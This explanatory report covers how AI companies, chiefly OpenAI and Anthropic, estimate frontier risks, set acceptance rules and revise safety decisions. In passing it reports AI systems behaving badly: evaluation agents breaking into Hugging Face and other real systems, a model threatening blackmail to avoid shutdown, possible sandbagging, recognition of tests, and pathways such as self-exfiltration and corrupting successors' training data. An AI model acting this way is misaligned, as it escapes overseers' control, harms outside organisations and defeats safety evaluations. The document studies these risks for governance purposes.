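# How AI companies decide to accept risks for expected benefits, and how those decisions are contested and reversed

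## What is decided when a company accepts an AI risk

An AI company has trained a new model. Its tests cannot rule out that the model would help an attacker break into hospitals or power stations, and rivals are a few months behind. The company's leaders can release the model, restrict it to vetted users, delay it while they gather evidence, add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, or abandon it.

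Unless a company's leaders abandon a model, some chance of severe harm remains. Leaders who go ahead accept that chance because they expect the model to do more good than harm, for example in medical research or in defending hospitals. The severe risks covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Much of the public record on such decisions comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

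In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in the company's rules. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists OpenAI's first steps. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, and continued developing it under those conditions. OpenAI took these steps because it could not rule out the ability, and did not claim to have shown that Astra had it.

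### The decisions that carry the risk

A company has usually accepted some risk from a model well before releasing it to the public, which is the step outsiders mostly see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, when the company trains and tests it in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

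**Starting or continuing a training run.** A model can do damage while it is still being trained. During reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, current models run code and use other software tools. Models can also do damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing required for the work it covered. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier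 AI training* held that continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier should require structured safety documentation.

Companies routinely start training runs, but publicly announced halts are rare. A second came that November, when Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

**Internal deployment.** This too is routine, and outsiders may hear of it late or not at all. The main worry is what the model might do with the access employees give it, more than how employees might misuse the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) points out that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to publish an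 analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of this kind significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process that comes before internal deployment.

**Public release.** Release is the most familiar and best documented of these decisions. A company can release a model to a few testers, to vetted customers or to everyone. It can also hold a model back, as OpenAI did in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused general release of all its new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

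**Open weights.** A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned parameters that make it work, lets anyone copy, run and alter the model. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can later add a filter, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies that other people hold, and those people can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers routinely publish weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they seldom face this decision, though theft of the weights would have much the same result.

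**Changing the rules.** A company can also accept more risk without changing any model, by amending its safety framework, the published rules it uses to assess and respond to severe risks. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards required it to protect against. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was many users getting around the safeguards. That may well be correct, but the change meant that protection that had previously fallen short of the standard could now meet it.

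Such changes used to be rare. Anthropic's dated list (2026) shows four versions of its policy in the twenty months to May 2025. A comprehensive rewrite followed in February 2026, then three revisions by the end of May and a fourth in July. Not all of these changes loosened the policy; one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, the power to request outside review of the company's risk assessments.

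### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A company's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Capability threshold | A described level of dangerous ability which, once a model reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards | The model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon |
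| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | A filter stops most requests for help with a weapon, and a few get through |
| Absolute risk | The total chance and size of harm from a model, whatever other companies do | The chance that someone uses this model in a deadly attack this year |
| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds to what other available AI systems already cause | Close to nothing, if anyone can download an equally helpful model |
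| Acceptance rule | The test that says whether a company may take a given residual risk | "Release only if the yearly chance of such an attack stays below a stated figure" |
| System card | The document a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and safeguards | In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |

An example with invented figures shows how residual, absolute and marginal risk differ. Suppose that a model without safeguards would create a 100 in 100,000 chance each year of a deadly attack carried out with its help. Safeguards stop nine in ten such attacks, which leaves a residual risk of 10 in 100,000. This is also an absolute risk, because it does not take account of what other companies do. Now suppose that if the company withheld its model, eight in ten of the remaining attackers would get the same help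 from a rival's model. Withholding it would prevent only the other two in ten attacks, so the marginal risk is 2 in 100,000. If the company's limit is 5 in 100,000, it must withhold the model under a rule that counts absolute risk, but may release the same model with the same safeguards under a rule that counts marginal risk.

Real rules rarely contain a number like that. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite made that promise partly dependent on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs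 them during development, which is why the finding on Astra immediately affected work inside the company. Under either policy, a company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but crossing it changes what the company must do first, and somebody must still judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from the system cards that accompany new models. Each report must contain a risk-benefit determination, which is a written conclusion on whether the expected benefits justify the risks the company has identified.

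### Why these are not ordinary product decisions

Unlike someone who buys a faulty kettle, the victim of a weapon built with an AI model's help did not choose the product. The victim may never have heard of the model, has no contract with its developer and could not have avoided the danger by buying something else. The usual commercial warnings, such as complaints and lost sales, also work poorly here, because the customer is the attacker and has no reason to complain or stop using the model.

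The probabilities are also unusually hard to estimate. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that damage a reactor's core, and the Food and Drug Administration generally wants studies of a drug's effects on predefined measures of health. For weapons made with the help of future AI systems, Karnofsky found no such systems to study, no past incidents and no statistics for estimating frequency. Good evidence might not be available until a dangerous system exists.

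The record has grown slightly since then to include a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in, which changed how OpenAI trains its models. But no one can estimate from a single intrusion how often attacks will kill large numbers of people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists sparse or missing historical data as an unsolved problem, especially for harms that are improbable and very severe.

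Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they build and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He objects to the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. His argument seems right, and it is why companies have more to decide than whether to release a model. It also means that a company estimating its risk is largely judging its own work.

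The company also gains from going ahead. Drug makers gain when their drugs are approved, but they do not grant the approval. An AI company applies thresholds that it wrote itself, usually with revenue and competitive position at stake. It may have motives other than money. Amodei argues for staying at the front because a leading company can draw its rivals towards safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. A sincere belief in this argument favours release, as revenue does, so an outsider cannot tell from a release which one motivated the company. A delay is more informative, because the company gives something up by waiting.

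### From GPT-2 to published frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI had no published framework for such decisions and devised the staged release for this case. Companies began publishing written rules in 2023. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The UK government's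 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise recommended setting thresholds in advance, attaching safeguards to each, and being ready to pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later compared such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that conditions for halting development were among their shared features. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on these voluntary documents, and by 2026 large developers had legal duties to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, exists largely to meet the Californian and European requirements, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the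 company's own approach.

### The order of the steps

Established risk management follows a standard sequence, which Ziosi and colleagues use to organise their survey. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe that would be, and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again. The criteria come first because people who already know the result may be tempted to choose a standard that it meets.

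AI companies follow this sequence loosely, and their decisions stay open to change for longer than it suggests. Specialists estimate the risk. The company applies an acceptance rule to the risk that remains after safeguards, and weighs the expected benefits. Someone with the authority to accept the risk then signs off. Employees who disagree may object before or after the decision, and new evidence or outside pressure can later lead the company to reconsider it.

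## Estimating the risk for the people who decide

A company's leaders receive risk estimates in a very short form. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is about a hundred pages long, and its summary ends with four ratings, one for each type of harm the company assessed. The longest is "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no probabilities, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which ratings come from measurements and which from staff opinion.

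### From a threat to a rating

Anthropic starts by choosing which harms to assess, and in February it chose four. A model might sabotage the organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It might speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations. It might help individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic calls "non-novel". Or it might help better-funded teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

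Any harm left off the list gets no rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks have no category of their own, but understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves. Changing what a category covers can also change its rating. In February the sabotage category covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as well as deliberate harm. By August Anthropic had renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and excluded innocent mistakes, so the two ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

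Within this category Anthropic lists eight pathways to disaster, including a model holding back effort on safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but objects to treating it as complete. A company that prepares only for those eight dangers learns little about how it would cope with others.

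Next, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. In February they found that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, did long software tasks to a high standard but was far from automating research. How a model behaves is harder to establish. The August argument depends heavily on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine human oversight on purpose without leaving signs. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim about covert capabilities is false, many of its other claims fail too.

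Staff then judge the safeguards. To keep people from using its models to make weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, vets users who ask for exemptions, and guards the model's weights against theft. It relies largely on monitoring to protect against misaligned models. Anthropic reasons that a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz doubts this, partly because a dangerous attempt might look much like the minor misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate.

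The last step combines all this into a rating of the residual risk. In August Anthropic divided naturally arising misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

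The total is the sum of the three terms. Mowshowitz accepts this formula as true by definition but sees no way to measure the terms. Anthropic describes them with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and reasons from those to a phrase for the total.

### What changed between February and August

The February ratings below come from Anthropic's summary. The August ratings come from three accounts written on the day the report came out and the day after: Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and a blogger's reading for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

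| Type of harm | February 2026, as first published | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | No higher than low; February's rating corrected to low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

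Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after a summer of incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The rating rose mainly because Anthropic trusted its own argument less, rather than because it had found its models to be more dangerous. Senior people inside the company had argued both for and against the change.

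The rating for automated research probably changed before August. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public February report after METR criticized the section on automated research, and the security blogger describes the August rating as staying at "low".

The rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but the threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new description. Leaders comparing the two reports would see an unchanged rating, even though the models may have met the old threshold.

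### When the tests run out

The measurements were weakest for automated research. By February, models scored so close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests in this area that a better model could hardly score higher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, which had seen some non-public material, judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low".

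The survey had some value because people who work with a model every day may notice limits that no test captures. But 16 colleagues can all overlook the same thing, and no outsider can repeat the survey.

By August Anthropic had more evidence, but it was mixed, and someone had to decide which results were the better guide to the risk. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company's revised threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On a general index of ability, however, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates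 with about a month of progress.

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

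In November METR assessed the August rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. The two differed over whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the models appeared to have crossed it.

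METR also had to rely on staff opinion. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. A programmer may well finish some tasks 12 times faster without the company's research speeding up as much. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to base a rating on how productive employees feel.

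### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is informative only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model always passes their test while a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that it passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.9%.

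Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment of misalignment that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. The models may also understand more than researchers think about how people monitor them, which would weaken the case that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) describes a related worry that a model might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, either because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or because it wants to be deployed or to face less monitoring. More realistic tests help, but the methods for measuring how often models recognise tests are also imperfect.

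Anthropic argues that recognition only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that recognition undermines the assessment most when the model is dangerous, which is the case that matters. The arithmetic above supports Mowshowitz, because recognition makes no difference to a safe model's result.

Tests can also exaggerate danger. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its users) relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce such behaviour and had removed the model's other options one by one. The experiment showed what the model could do under pressure, but gave little evidence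 of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

### Evidence from the company that wants to proceed

Anthropic runs most of the tests, chooses which results to publish and writes the rating. Outside review is the main check on this, and its strength has depended on what Anthropic allowed reviewers to see and publish.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

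In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, before both the February rating and METR's review. This happened during a cybersecurity test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that incidents can go unnoticed for months, so how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

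The October review of the August misalignment section drew on much less information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, used only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

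In November METR had far more access but could publish far less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions freely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction it explains.

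METR takes no payment for this work and relies on donations, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It is fairly independent as a reviewer but still needs the companies' cooperation.

As an unusual internal check, Anthropic also gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model described the misalignment section as candid on the whole, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without first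 addressing them in more detail. As the review acknowledged, a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models. Its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise because they ran against Anthropic's interest.

None of this suggests that Anthropic routinely hides bad news. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but came to value them because they disclose alarming things the company did not have to reveal. Distortion is more likely to come from how the company interprets ambiguous evidence. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the most reassuring one.

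### Filters that were not running

In February, Anthropic based its rating for non-novel weapons partly on its classifiers, which were not running on one large part of its traffic at the time. This traffic came from people Anthropic pays through outside vendors to converse with its models and judge the answers, and it uses the results in training. No biological classifier blocked anything on the platforms they used from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed.

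The vendors screened these workers, and many of the vendors could not have stopped even an attacker with limited resources. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. This seems fair, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

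Anthropic still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered these platforms at all. The company had focused on testing how well the classifiers worked where they ran. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests gives no protection against requests that bypass it, and a determined attacker will look for ways to bypass it. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought.

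The search for cybersecurity incidents went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts, which included the January incident with Opus 4.6, and noticed only when gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The people who decide have reason to ask what share of the traffic any safeguard or search covered, and who confirmed that it was switched on.

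### Words and numbers

Even a sound risk assessment can be summarized with the wrong word. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body had it as "very low". In a similar but less clear-cut case, the February report describes all four risks as low just below a table that rates three of them "very low". Such errors would be obvious if the two terms stood for different probabilities.

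Risk ratings expressed in words are also hard to add up. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this alone rules out "very low" for the overall risk, since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Numerical estimates would have made the problem obvious. A single word also doesn't separate the size of a risk from confidence in the estimate. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because its confidence had fallen, but by the security blogger's account it kept the rating for automated research at "low" even though its confidence had fallen there too.

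One remedy is to define the words as ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be an enormous risk, so an AI company would need a scale that distinguishes much smaller probabilities.

A more ambitious remedy is structured expert judgement, a family of methods for getting usable numbers where data are scarce. An organiser splits the problem into parts and asks each expert separately for a best estimate and a range. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, which the organiser combines. In Roger Cooke's version, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

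Suppose such a panel fills in the three terms of Anthropic's formula. It puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency at 1 in 1,000, the chance that this would lead to catastrophe without safeguards at 1 in 10, and the share of cases the safeguards would miss at 1 in 5. Their product is 2 in 100,000, so the model passes if the leaders' limit is 5 in 100,000. But if the panel's range for the first term reaches 1 in 50, the total could be as high as 40 in 100,000, and the leaders know that the first term most needs more work. They can also see that without the safeguards, the central estimate would rise to 10 in 100,000, twice the limit.

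A verbal rating supports none of these calculations, but it is quick to produce and does not imply a precision that nobody has. Numbers from a panel are opinions that can look like measurements, and several experts can make the same mistake. There is no record of AI catastrophes to score their estimates against, so experts who are accurate on easier questions may not be accurate on this one. These are good reasons to publish ranges with the assumptions behind them, but weaker reasons to prefer words, because someone who writes "very low" has made a similar guess without disclosing it.

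Anthropic already uses numbers for part of the problem. In the February report, it counts a sabotage pathway as a priority if it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by something like 50%, reasoning that the expected harm would then be about half that of the catastrophe. A range can help even when it doesn't settle whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's interval for the pace of progress, 1.5 to 2.8, includes a doubling, so leaders who see it know that they may already have crossed their threshold, which they could not learn from the phrase "low, with less confidence".

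## Choosing a rule for how much risk is acceptable

Even with a risk estimate, in words or in numbers, a company's leaders need an acceptance rule to decide whether to go ahead. The same model can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another, as in the earlier example of absolute and marginal risk.

Leaders can choose among four basic rules. They can set a fixed ceiling on absolute risk. They can keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it saves. They can put the ceiling on marginal risk, or do without a ceiling and weigh each model's risks against its benefits. Regulators of other dangerous industries often combine a fixed ceiling with continued reduction. Anthropic gave up a ceiling of its own in 2026, and critics called this a broken promise.

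### A fixed ceiling on absolute risk

Under this rule, a company or its regulator sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and the activity may not go ahead while the estimated probability is above that limit.

| Field | What the ceiling limits | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| UK workplaces | A worker's chance of dying from the job | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK industrial hazards | The chance of death for a member of the public exposed to the hazard | 1 in 10,000 a year |
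| US nuclear power | A nearby resident's chance of prompt death in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

The UK limits come from the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator, and the nuclear goal comes from a 1986 policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes the aviation figure in a survey of what AI companies could borrow from other fields.

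An AI company cannot simply copy one of these figures. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The UK limits in the table cap the risk to each individual, so they are a poor guide to disasters that strike everyone at once. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would just meet the UK limit for members of the public, yet the expected toll would be 800,000 lives a year. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents with many victims.

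A limit on risk must also cover every way the harm could happen. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. A company that sets a separate limit for each new danger, without lowering the others, allows itself more risk overall. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often do not explain how to add them up.

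Setting a risk ceiling in advance keeps people from changing the standard to suit the result. It also lets a company compare dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it helps most. But a ceiling is only as reliable as the risk estimate compared against it. Someone who cannot move the ceiling may be tempted to lower the estimate instead, and AI risk is uncertain enough to make that easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps towards an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

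Because estimates are so unreliable, they recommend using ceilings mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would choose a ceiling, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and identify which abilities would push the risk too high. Suppose the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack made possible by the model, and 20 groups a year try to carry one out. To stay under the ceiling, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 20,000. No practical experiment could detect a difference that small. But staff can test whether the model guides a novice through a specific, difficult laboratory step. They can make that ability the threshold if they judge that models without it stay under the ceiling.

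Koessler and colleagues think that until risk estimates improve, ceilings should inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the level. That seems right whether or not the estimates improve, because the people at risk have no say in a company's choice.

### Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law has required employers since 1974 to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This usually means they must add a further safeguard unless it would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The rule is known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and has spread to nuclear power, space flight and shipping. Regulators usually apply it between two fixed levels of risk. They prohibit any activity above the upper level, whatever the cost of reducing the risk, and require no further reductions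 below the lower level.

The word "grossly" tilts the comparison towards safety. Suppose a model carries a residual risk of 10 in 100,000 a year of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. A better filter would halve that risk. If the company values a life at $10 million, the filter is worth $500,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at any higher price. If "grossly" means ten times, the company must pay up to $5 million a year. If the attack would kill a million people, that limit rises to $5 billion a year.

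The answer depends on how bad the attack would be, which nobody knows, but many safeguards cost so little that they would pass on any plausible estimate of the harm. Switching on the filters that were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have been one of them. If the company already thought its risk was below a fixed ceiling, the ceiling would not have required that step, but ALARP would have.

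Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it makes organisations too cautious and stifles innovation. AI companies could also abuse it to avoid safeguards. A safeguard that delays a release by three months may cost little in wages, but if the company counts lost revenue and lost ground to rivals, almost any delay will look disproportionate. Without a ceiling on risk, ALARP also lets a company accept a 5% chance of catastrophe if reducing it would be too expensive.

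Neither OpenAI's 2026 framework nor Anthropic's current policy contains this test. Anthropic comes closest, by promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost. This promise resembles the "best available technology" standard from older industries. It is less demanding than ALARP because Anthropic doesn't have to look for safeguards that no competitor has built.

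### A ceiling on marginal risk

Leaders deciding about one model can change only the risk that model adds. If criminals will attack hospitals with or without it, holding its developer responsible for every attack makes little sense. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think it is usually better to limit the added risk than the total risk. They would state the increase in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

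A rule that limits how much risk a model adds is hard to apply because the company must decide what to compare the model with. The baseline could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. If the rule allows each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases can add up to a large increase in risk without any of them breaking the rule.

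A baseline fixed at a past date prevents this drift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Both companies use these baselines to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they also allow comparisons with what competitors are doing now.

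Adding up risks across companies is a harder problem. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, and each has a ceiling of 0.5% on marginal risk, so all five models pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.996^5, or about 0.980. Together the companies have created a risk of about 2%, which nobody decided was acceptable.

In this case each company adds a small amount to the total risk. If one of them withdrew, the total would fall from 1.98% to 1.59%. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the withdrawal would save about 39,000 lives on average. The company cannot excuse its share by pointing to the other four, because their models do not make its own less dangerous.

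Now suppose that the whole 2% comes from one group of attackers, who could get the same help from any of the five models. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers use another and the risk stays the same. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

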